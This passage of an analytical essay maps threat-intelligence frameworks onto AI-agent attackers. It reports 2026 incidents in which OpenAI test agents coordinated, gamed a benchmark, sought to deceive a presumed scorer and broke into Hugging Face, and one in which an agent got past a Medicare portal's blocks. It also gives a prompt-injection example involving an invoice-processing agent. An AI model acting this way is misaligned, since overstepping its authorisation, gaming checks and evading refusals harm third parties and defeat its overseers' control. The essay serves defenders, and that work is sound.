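# Threat intelligence and defence priorities when autonomous AI systems are among the attackers

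## How defenders describe attackers and decide what to protect

Cyber threat intelligence is analysed information about the people and groups who attack computer systems, which defenders use to decide how to protect those systems. The field took much of its present shape in the decade after 2010, when a few teams in the American defence industry, government and research institutions published methods for studying intruders and using what they learned to rank defences. Those teams had human intruders in mind. AI systems can now carry out parts of an intrusion, and sometimes choose the steps themselves, so defenders have to ask how much of the older practice still applies. Answering that requires knowing the field's vocabulary, its best-known tools, and the assumptions about attackers built into those tools.

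### One intrusion, from first access to extortion

The following case is invented, but every step in it is routine in ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key.

Four people who have worked together for two years decide to attack a haulage company with 300 employees. One collects the names of accounts staff from the company's website. Another hides a remote-control program in a spreadsheet that looks like an overdue invoice and emails it to a clerk from an address one letter away from a real supplier's. When the clerk opens the file, it exploits a flaw in the office software that the company has not yet patched and installs the program, which contacts a server the group rents under a false name.

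From then on, a member of the group can type commands on the clerk's computer. He spends nine working days inside the network. He maps it, pulls an administrator's password from the computer's memory, and uses the password to reach the file server and the backup server. He copies the payroll and the customer contracts. Late on a Friday, when the office is empty, he deletes the backups and encrypts the file server. On Monday the staff find a ransom note. The company must pay in cryptocurrency within a week, or it will lose the files and the group will publish the contracts.

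### What defenders collect

Defenders would call these four people a threat actor, meaning the person, group or system they believe is behind hostile activity. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes threat intelligence as covering threat actors and their methods, the vulnerabilities they exploit and the traces they leave.

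The haulage company could have used such information at three levels. Strategic intelligence helps the board decide what to fund. If extortion groups have begun to target transport firms, for example, offline backups are worth the money. Operational intelligence describes particular campaigns and helps the head of the security team. If the team knows that this group sends fake invoices, stays inside the network for nearly two weeks and strikes before a weekend, it can rehearse for that. Technical intelligence applies most directly to the computer systems, and Kime (2017), in *Threat Intelligence*, lists its uses as hunting for unknown threats, recommending countermeasures and feeding indicators to security tools.

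An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of an attack. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, distinguishes atomic indicators, such as a network or email address, from computed ones, such as a file's hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents, and it changes when they change. The fake supplier's address and the spreadsheet's hash are both indicators. If another haulier had received the same spreadsheet a week earlier and shared its hash, the company's mail filter could have stopped it. But the group can rent a new server or alter one byte of the file, and the corresponding indicator will no longer match.

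Behaviour is harder for attackers to change. A behavioural indicator now usually means a pattern of actions that looks suspicious in its context even if the rules permit each action. (Hutchins and his co-authors used the term more narrowly, for combinations of the simpler traces.) Such indicators are difficult to use because the same action can be routine in one context and suspicious in another. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the design paper for a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to work out where they are on a network, but support staff also run it throughout the day, so an alarm at every use would overwhelm analysts. The same command is worth investigating if it runs on an accounts clerk's computer and an administrator logs in from that computer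 within the hour.

Defenders describe attackers' behaviour in terms of tactics and techniques so that the description carries over from one victim to the next. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as reading the passwords out of memory. The exact commands the attacker used would be a procedure. Tactics, techniques and procedures are together abbreviated as TTP.

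### Four tools, applied to the same intrusion

The Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins and his co-authors introduced, divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (the link back to the attacker's server), and actions on objectives. The intruder must complete every phase, so blocking any one stops the attack. For each phase, defenders list what they have in place to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the intruder's efforts. Patching the office software, for instance, would have denied exploitation at the haulage company. A phase with no entry is a candidate for the next investment.

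The paper's evidence is three attacks on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March the company's analysts caught an email to five employees with a PDF attached that would have installed a backdoor, a hidden way in. The next day the same sender sent a second email with the same backdoor, but through a different network address. The third email, on 23 March, had a new sender and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft and to defenders, for which no patch existed until May. But the attackers had reused the backdoor and the network address from the 4 March email, which let the defenders stop the attack. This is one campaign, described by the inventors of the method, so it shows that reuse can expose an intruder but not how often intruders reuse enough to be caught.

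The Kill Chain divides an attack into finer stages before entry than after it. This suits ransomware poorly, since most of the nine days at the haulage company fall into the seventh phase. ATT&CK, the catalogue that Strom et al. describe, breaks down the activity after entry in more detail. The table compares the two for the invented case.

| What the group did | Kill Chain phase | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique |
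|---|---|---|---|
| Collected staff names from the website | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Search Victim-Owned Websites |
| Hid a program in a spreadsheet | Weaponization | Resource Development | Develop Capabilities |
| Emailed it to the clerk | Delivery | Initial Access | Phishing |
| Ran code through the software flaw | Exploitation | Execution | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Set the program to restart with the computer | Installation | Persistence | Boot or Logon Autostart Execution |
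| Linked it to the rented server | Command and control | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol |
| Read a password out of memory | Actions on objectives | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping |
| Moved to the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Remote Services |
| Copied out payroll and contracts | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |
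| Deleted the backups | Actions on objectives | Impact | Inhibit System Recovery |
| Encrypted the files | Actions on objectives | Impact | Data Encrypted for Impact |

ATT&CK belongs to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to find them. The first public version, released in May 2015, listed 96 techniques under nine tactics. *Adversary Models*, a Portland State University course page, calls ATT&CK the industry standard for describing threats at the level of techniques.

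MITRE draws most of the entries from published reports of real incidents, mostly the work of groups that analysts suspect of long, well-funded espionage campaigns. This keeps speculative attacks out, but it also means the catalogue lags behind attackers. For example, MITRE added the Impact tactic, which covers the last two rows of the table, to ATT&CK only in 2019, after targeted ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had become too common to leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes both frameworks as organised around observed behaviour and built in retrospect. Companies also keep most incidents private, as Strom et al. acknowledge.

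A security team can mark which ATT&CK techniques it could detect or prevent, then use the gaps to set its spending priorities. Strom's paper warns against treating the result as a checklist, because no organisation can cover every technique. It also advises against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

For the question of who was behind an attack, analysts often turn to the Diamond Model. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, break an intrusion into events, and in each event an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. When the fake invoice arrives at the haulage company, the victim is the clerk and her employer, the capability is the booby-trapped spreadsheet, and the infrastructure is the lookalike email address. The adversary corner is blank, which Caltagirone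 and his co-authors expect of most events at the time of discovery. Formally an event is an ordered list in which every entry carries its own degree of confidence:

E = ⟨⟨adversary, confidence⟩, ⟨capability, confidence⟩, ⟨infrastructure, confidence⟩, ⟨victim, confidence⟩, …⟩

The remaining entries record such things as the time, the phase and the resources the attacker needed.

Analysts fill in the blanks by moving along the edges of the diamond, which they call pivoting. The program in the spreadsheet contains the address of the rented server. Other companies may have seen traffic to that server, and their reports may connect it to a group that someone already tracks. The model also separates the operator, who does the breaking in, from the customer, who benefits. In the attack on the haulage company, the same four people are both operator and customer. If a competitor had hired them, the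 defenders would have had reason to expect that the attackers were interested in the contracts and would perhaps try again.

STRIDE starts from the system and doesn't require defenders to identify an attacker. Engineers at Microsoft devised it in 1999 as a checklist for software designers. Its name is an acronym for six things that can go wrong: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action because no record proves it), information disclosure (reading data without permission), denial of service (putting a service out of use), and elevation of privilege (gaining powers beyond those of one's account). An engineer reviewing the haulage company's backup server would ask about each in turn, including whether someone with a stolen password could pose as the administrator and whether that one account could delete every copy. The answers make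 up a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong with a given system and how. STRIDE would have exposed the weakness of the backups before any group took an interest in them, but it can't show whether any group will.

### From description to priority

No organisation can fix everything such exercises turn up. To rank the results, defenders commonly use a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

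In an article for SANS, a security training institute, Michael Cloppert, one of the three inventors of the Kill Chain, defines vulnerability as a weakness or exposure in the system, impact as the damage if protection fails, and threat as the attacker. He divides threat into intent, opportunity and capability, and compares these to the detective's motive, opportunity and means. The group in the invented case has the intent (it wants money and thinks a haulier will pay), the opportunity (an unpatched program and a clerk who handles invoices), and the capability (a working exploit and someone who knows how to move through a network). A threat requires all three together, according to *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, an article on the meaning of the term.

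Suppose the company scores each factor from 1 to 5. With this group in mind, it gives the file server 4 for threat, 3 for vulnerability and 5 for impact, which multiply to 60. It gives its public website 2, 4 and 1, which multiply to 8. The file server comes first even though the website is more vulnerable, which is why a severity score for a software flaw cannot settle priorities by itself. The scores are judgements on an arbitrary scale, so the company can use them to rank the two systems but not to conclude that the file server's risk is seven and a half times the website's.

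What defenders protect first depends heavily on how they read the attacker's intent. Cloppert reasons that if an investigation shows a group is after data, its victims have little reason to worry that it will knock their systems offline. That was sensible advice about spies, but following it against an extortion group would have left the backups unguarded. He also holds that defenders can do little about impact, which seems too pessimistic for ransomware, since an offline copy of the files prevents much of the damage.

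### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model alone only produces text. Its scaffolding, the code and tools around it, lets it plan and act by giving it the goal, running each command it writes, returning the result and prompting it for the next. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, cites a trial in which researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere told an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so for about $1,000, with one human intervention that proved unnecessary. The loop works the same way when the goal is an intrusion.

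### What the tools assume about people

Bollinger and her co-authors observe that threat-intelligence frameworks assume attackers have human motives, work on human timescales and face human cognitive and organisational limits. STRIDE mostly avoids these assumptions because it describes systems rather than attackers. Five assumptions appear in the other three tools and in the way defenders use the risk formula.

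In the Diamond Model, adversaries attack to satisfy familiar needs, such as income, acceptance among other hackers or business profit, and the victim has something that meets the need. Analysts can therefore infer what attackers want from the targets they choose and the data they take, and use that to predict what they will try next. For example, a group that wants a ransom will go for whatever a haulier cannot work without.

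Skilled labour is scarce, and a team of four does not have enough expert hours to prepare a new exploit, backdoor and set of servers for every victim. Hutchins and his co-authors write that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure for their attacks to be economical, and the value of indicators depends on this reuse. Zhang's scheme for profiling threat actors shows how much analysts think in terms of such limits. Its six attributes are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

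The attacker in these papers also works at a person's pace. In the Kill Chain paper, the link to the attacker's server gives intruders "hands on the keyboard", and the malware of the espionage groups it describes needs someone to operate it. Defenders gain an advantage if they update their defences faster than the attacker changes his methods. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin had one day to do this between the first and second intrusion attempts, and nineteen more before the third. Caltagirone and his co-authors note that the times of events, collected over months, can also reveal an adversary's pattern of life, such as lunch breaks or public holidays.

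The frameworks describe attackers who go to some trouble to avoid being found, though none lists fear of punishment as a premise. The Diamond Model has a separate category for infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, such as a hijacked computer or email account, and hides where the attack came from. The group in the invented case rented its server under a false name. Governments rely on fear of punishment when they publish indictments, hoping to deter others, and that fear is part of what makes attribution worth the expense.

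Finally, attackers leave traces when they deal with associates. Bollinger and her co-authors write that conventional threat intelligence relies on mapping relationships, affiliations and communications. For example, four people who share a ransom have to talk to one another, agree on the split and move the money. They may also buy a stolen password from a stranger or look for a fifth member on a forum. An analyst can learn of any of these exchanges, and a member who feels cheated can go to the police.

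## When an AI system is the attacker and when it is the attacker's tool

Suppose the four people who attacked the haulage company had asked a language model to write the fake invoice. The invoice would have been better written, but the group would still have picked the company, planned the nine days inside its network and typed the commands. The model would have been a tool, like the rented server, and defenders would still have been looking for people. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists a real case of this kind from November 2025, in which someone impersonated Australian government welfare services in a large phishing campaign, purportedly with the help of AI.

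An AI agent counts as an attacker, rather than a tool, when it chooses the steps of an attack itself. "Chooses" means only that a step came from the model's output and not from a person's instruction. It implies nothing about what the system experiences, if anything. This includes cases where a group gives an agent the name of a target company and leaves it to work unsupervised. Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack.

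### Four questions about an attack

AI attackers differ in who chose their target, who chose their means, whose access they used, and who could stop them. The haulage company example can illustrate the possibilities.

A directed agent carries out an attack that a person ordered. The group names the haulage company, and the agent decides which computers to search and which passwords to try. It works from the group's rented server and later also uses access it has stolen from the clerk and the administrator. The group can stop the agent by closing the program. If the group rents the model, the inference provider (the company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it) can also stop the agent.

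A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that an outsider has turned to hostile ends. Say the haulage company has an agent that reads incoming invoices and enters them in the accounts. The group hides a line of text in an invoice, telling the agent to email the company's customer contracts to a certain address. The group has chosen the target, and the agent works out how to comply. The agent uses access the company gave it, so there is no stolen password to notice. The company can switch the agent off once it discovers the hijacking.

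An overstepping agent pursues a task somebody gave it by taking hostile or unauthorised steps that nobody ordered. The haulage company might ask its agent to find out why a supplier's delivery figures differ from its own. The supplier's website blocks access to the detailed records, so the agent finds a password in an old email, logs in and copies them. For the supplier, this is an intrusion by a customer, even though the company never asked its agent to break in.

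An escaped agent runs on resources that its developer and operator no longer control. Only that loss of control identifies it as escaped, because it may be selecting targets itself or still following an old order. The owners of the computers it occupies could cut it off, but they may not know it is there.

| Kind of agent | Who chose the target | Who chose the means | Whose access it uses | Who could stop it |
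|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | The person who ordered the attack | The agent, wholly or partly | The attacker's, then whatever it steals | The person who ordered it; often the inference provider |
| Hijacked | An outsider | The agent, within the outsider's instructions | The legitimate operator's | The legitimate operator |
| Overstepping | The agent, or a person who wanted something harmless from that target | The agent | The operator's, then whatever it finds or steals | The operator and the developer |
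| Escaped | The agent, or a person whose order it still follows | The agent | Stolen or rented resources | Only whoever owns the computers it runs on |

### What Hugging Face saw

The fullest record of overstepping agents comes from July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, told users that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes users' data. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend.

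Hugging Face's log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack. It could not tell which model the system used, but suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions imply that someone who wanted to get into Hugging Face had directed the agent. The company reported the attack to the police.

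OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a Hugging Face customer. After reading the disclosure, it asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company discovered that the intruder was its own agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing connected it with Hugging Face at first. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its own investigators knew the intruder had taken them. OpenAI adds that those investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account on the third company's platform. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and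 the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What had happened at OpenAI

OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the isolation failed.

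The Hugging Face breach followed earlier failures at OpenAI. According to the company, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on a shared internal service by mid-May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the importance of the agents' messages. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

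OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it reasons towards its next action. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact anything non-public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events as follows.

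OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Late on 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, left a message asking others for ideas. This became a message board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

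By the morning of 12 July the agents had spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI counts 41 compromised production workers (the units that process users' datasets) and four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. Early that day a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect some outside process killed them but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face later said that the agents had opened five datasets of customer content in total, all apparently connected with the kind of test the agents were taking.

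### Why Hugging Face

Hugging Face said the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, according to extracts that the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's report also describes agents that looked for answers online. But the outside investigators concluded that the agents already had the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours of starting the board the agents had found a cheat that worked for every task, by reconstructing how the test generates its flags.

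The agents held back the reconstructed flag because they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues interpret most of the attack on Hugging Face as a search for clues to how this scorer worked, so that the agents could deceive it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have handed in the reconstructed flag and passed.

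Some of the evidence for this reading comes from a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In their chains of thought, 97 gave the scorer as a reason, and 89 gave finding a solution to their task or looking at other agents' attempts. When each agent was assigned a single main reason, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, sorted the transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They also found the two reasons hard to tell apart. Under either explanation, the agents were seeking a better test result, and neither explanation involves an interest in Hugging Face's business or its customers.

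In this case, no person chose the target. On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others for credentials. Most of the others joined only after the break-in had begun, and about a quarter of the 100 sampled agents cited an assignment from another agent. Many agents therefore got the target from a message, much as a hijacked agent would. They would count as hijacked if a human outsider had posted those messages, but every message came from agents in the same tests, so it is better to treat the group as one overstepping attacker.

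The agents also chose how to carry out the attack. They gained access with credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public, and then with others that they took from Hugging Face itself. They operated from an environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company.

OpenAI could have stopped the models on any day of the attack, because they ran on its computers throughout, but it did not know there was anything to stop. It ended the tests on 20 July, as soon as it saw their connection to the attack. The models were therefore not escaped agents in the sense defined above. Hugging Face and many others wrote that the agent had "escaped its sandbox", which is true in the sense that the agent's commands reached outside machines.

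### Medicare, Anthropic and a campaign with people behind it

An earlier, smaller case came to light only afterwards. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia visited a statistics portal that academics use for aggregate figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The agent opened public and non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files onto an internal server.

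Neither the government nor OpenAI found any sign that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI says it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The delay in being told troubled the government more. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare payments, informed the national cyber security centre five days later, and the public learned of the incident on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a later article based on emails and texts, also found delays and worries in Canberra. Australia's own systems had not detected the incident, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the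 official investigation will look into why.

This case shows why defenders need to assess an agent's target and its means separately. The agent had a legitimate reason to visit a public statistics portal, since it was answering a question about Australian statistics. Officials also reviewed three other government sites that the agent may have visited and found the visits normal. The agent overstepped only when it got past a refusal. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, had no legitimate reason to be there. The Medicare pattern is harder for defenders to handle, because the visitor is welcome at first.

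Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case on 30 July that falls between attacker and tool. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Someone had ordered an attack, but only on a practice target. If an agent mistook a real company for part of the exercise, people chose the kind of action, the agent chose the steps, and the victim was a real company because of the faulty set-up. The agents still count as overstepping, because nobody ordered an attack on those three organisations, but the remedy lies mostly with whoever configures the tests.

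In GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people picked the targets and had Claude carry out most of the work. Claude was therefore a directed agent, and defenders could study a human adversary in the usual way. OpenAI expects attackers to start deliberately using large groups of cooperating agents as well. A victim of such an attack might find much the same traces in its logs as Hugging Face did, but in this case human attackers would have intended the attack.

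### The official categories

Standard risk assessment methods require organisations to classify an attacker. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a widely used guide from the American standards agency NIST, also known as SP 800-30, divides threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the victim's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software that has aged, run out of resources or met conditions outside its expected limits. Environmental sources are natural disasters and breakdowns of infrastructure beyond the organisation's control.

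The guide's adversarial class covers directed and hijacked agents well enough, because the person behind each agent belongs in that class and the agent is part of that person's capability. An escaped agent that attacks others would probably belong there too, although the guide lists only people and their organisations as adversaries.

An overstepping agent doesn't fit well into any of the guide's classes. Hugging Face treated its intruder as an adversary, and no other class would have made sense to anyone watching the logs on 12 July. Yet OpenAI sought nothing from Hugging Face, which suggests an accident, and OpenAI's staff did make mistakes in their everyday work, such as letting the test of 27 June run on. But the guide's accidental class doesn't cover an agent that looks for a second way in when the first one fails. The broken isolation was a structural failure at OpenAI, but at Hugging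 Face nothing had worn out or overloaded, and an intruder had deliberately fed its systems a malicious file. The environmental class fits only in the sense that Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI ran its tests.

The choice of class matters because the guide tells analysts to assess adversaries differently from the other classes. For an adversary, they rate capability, intent and targeting, and estimate how likely it is to start an attack. For the other classes, they rate the range of effects and estimate how often such events occur. An overstepping agent calls for parts of both methods. Hugging Face could not have foreseen the attack by asking who wanted to harm it, so a count of past incidents would have been more useful. But once the attack was under way, the agent tried one route after another, and only a capability rating would have accounted for that.

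VERIS, a scheme that the telecoms company Verizon developed for recording security incidents so that they can be compared, first classifies an actor as external to the victim, internal or a partner. Hugging Face can easily record the agents that attacked it as external. The same agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, which makes them internal to OpenAI, but VERIS sorts internal actors by job, such as developer or system administrator, and has no entry for a program that the company runs itself.

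The motive field is harder to fill in. Its values include financial gain, espionage, grudges and ideology, with "not applicable" for unintentional acts. "Not applicable" fits in that no person at OpenAI intended the break-in, but the agents' steps were hardly accidental. The nearest fit may be "convenience", which covers people who break a rule because it is in their way.

The AI Incident Database avoids these difficulties by starting from the AI system. Its entry on the Medicare case records that the agent entered the portal and that OpenAI notified the government. Analysts could bring this sensible division into the older schemes by replacing the current single field with two, one for the system that took the steps and one for the organisation responsible for it.

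### Does "threat actor" credit software with intentions?

Some people will object to the first of those two fields. They would argue that an actor has purposes and can answer for them, so calling a language model and its scaffolding a threat actor mistakes a machine for a person and conveniently moves the blame from a company to its product. Nobody treated the Morris worm as a threat actor when it spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. The courts convicted Robert Morris, the student who wrote it. Schneier draws this comparison and asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the same law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

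The worm comparison is a good one, but it also shows where the objection goes wrong. Morris had written every method his program could use, so a computer closed to those few methods was safe. The agent at the Medicare portal met repeated refusals and generated something else to try. To predict what such a system will do next, it is more useful for a defender to ask what result it is working towards, and which routes to that result are still open, than to ask what its programmer wrote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and it does not require anyone to settle whether the system really has intentions. Nor does the term "threat actor", because defenders use it for whatever they attribute hostile activity to, and they attribute that activity in order to predict and stop it.

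The worry about blame is more serious, but the Diamond Model's distinction between operator and customer helps to separate who carried out an attack from who is to blame for it. In the Hugging Face attack the agents were operators without a customer, since OpenAI gained nothing. OpenAI still built the models, switched off the safeguards and restarted the tests. That may or may not amount to an offence. Morris's appeal failed because intending to enter computers without permission was enough, whether or not he meant to damage them. No one at OpenAI seems to have intended unauthorised access, and The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believes there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The case against OpenAI would therefore have to rest on carelessness, starting with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and calling the agents threat actors does not weaken it.

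The objection does hold for how people write about such cases. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that many agents had stated in their chains of thought that Hugging Face lay outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The transcripts show that agents often stated the limit before acting and usually went ahead, but they don't establish that the agents knew they were doing wrong. Defenders can still conclude that telling an agent about a limit will not reliably keep it within that limit.

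### Can anyone separate the human's part from the machine's?

A second objection accepts that an agent can be an attacker but doubts that anyone can tell when it is. People write the task, build the scaffolding and train the model. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. If so, its staff also helped shape the means. The roles can also change from hour to hour during an attack. Suppose a member of the haulage group wakes up, reads his agent's notes, tells it to target the backups instead of the payroll, and goes back to sleep. The company would see one unbroken series of commands, even though a person had changed the target partway through.

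All of this is true, and it is a reason not to sort whole incidents into "human" and "AI". It is a much weaker objection to the four questions, because an analyst can ask them about each step. In the example, the agent chose the means all night and the man chose the target twice. An analyst who is unsure can attach a degree of confidence to each answer, as in the Diamond Model. The role of training helps to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and OpenAI can use that information to change its models. It does not mean that OpenAI's staff chose the attack, and Hugging Face could not have used the information on 12 July.

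Defenders can close the holes that agents used without knowing whether the AI system was the attacker or a tool, but the distinction helps them decide what to do about the attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* broadly argues that the Hugging Face attack was new in the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", and that the moves were familiar. For closing such holes, it rightly recommends familiar remedies, such as short-lived credentials and accounts with as few powers as possible. The response to the attacker depends on who is behind the agent. A criminal group whose attack fails may soon return with another agent, and the police may be able to arrest its members. If an agent has overstepped its instructions, the quickest remedy is to contact the company that runs it, since the company also wants the attack to stop.

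To do that, a victim has to know which company it is. Hugging Face learned a good deal from its logs about the access its attacker had used, and had strong grounds for thinking that a machine was choosing the attack methods. It could not learn from the logs who had chosen the target or who could call off the attack. It depended on OpenAI for those answers, and OpenAI did not have them until 20 July.

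## What takes the place of motive

Analysts ask why someone attacks because the answer helps them predict which targets the attacker will choose, how long they will keep trying, what will make them give up, and whether the threat of punishment will deter them. For the four people who attacked the haulage company, nine days of effort made sense because a ransom would pay for it. Had they found good offline backups, they would probably have moved on to another haulier. They might also avoid hospitals if they believed the police pursued those attacks harder. A former driver with a grudge would behave differently in all four respects, and would keep attacking this company even if the one next door were easier to rob.

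OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), the current text of the standard format in which organisations share threat intelligence, also links an attacker's motive to their likely behaviour. It gives the example of a vandal seeking notoriety, who may launch an intense attack and then quickly lose interest. Used this way, motive helps analysts predict what an attacker will do, and an analyst who faces an AI agent needs another basis for the same predictions.

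### Ten motives in search of an agent

A STIX record of a threat actor has an optional field for the main motivation, with ten suggested values. The table shows how well each value fits the haulage company's overstepping agent, which used a password it had found to copy a supplier's delivery records.

| STIX value | Meaning | Does it fit the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Harmless intent that inadvertently causes harm | Partly: the task was harmless, but the login was no slip |
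| Coercion | Acting for someone else out of fear of a loss | No: nobody threatened it |
| Dominance | Asserting superiority over a target | No |
| Ideology | Acting on beliefs and values | No |
| Notoriety | Seeking prestige | No |
| Organizational gain | Seeking an advantage over a competing organisation | No: the company wanted correct figures |
| Personal gain | Improving one's own finances | No |
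| Personal satisfaction | Curiosity, thrills, amusement | No |
| Revenge | Avenging a perceived wrong | No |
| Unpredictable | Acting without identifiable reason | No: the reason is plain |

"Accidental" comes closest, and it suits some cases well. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident of December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services had a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage as a by-product of the repair. The haulage agent's login, by contrast, was a means to its end, so an analyst who wrote "accidental" would lead colleagues to expect an intruder that stops when it is denied access. OASIS reserves "unpredictable" for truly random events and forbids its use as a default.

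STIX has a better place for this information, because it separates an actor's goals (what the actor is trying to do) from the motivation (why). In OASIS's example, an actor motivated by personal gain has the goal of stealing credit card numbers. The analyst can enter "Obtain the supplier's detailed delivery records" as a goal and leave the motivation blank.

Users may also add their own motives to the list, such as "assigned task". The list has changed before. An older version, STIX Project's *MotivationVocab 1.1*, split ideology into eight varieties and included ego and military motives. The definition of a threat actor is a bigger obstacle, because it covers only individuals, groups and organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". An overstepping agent is none of these and has no malicious intent. An analyst could get round the first problem by linking the actor to an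 identity of the class "system", which STIX provides for computer systems. Its example is a SIEM, a program that defenders use to collect security logs.

### Four sources of hostile behaviour

Instead of looking for a motive, an analyst can ask what set the agent on a course that led to the attack. There are four main possibilities.

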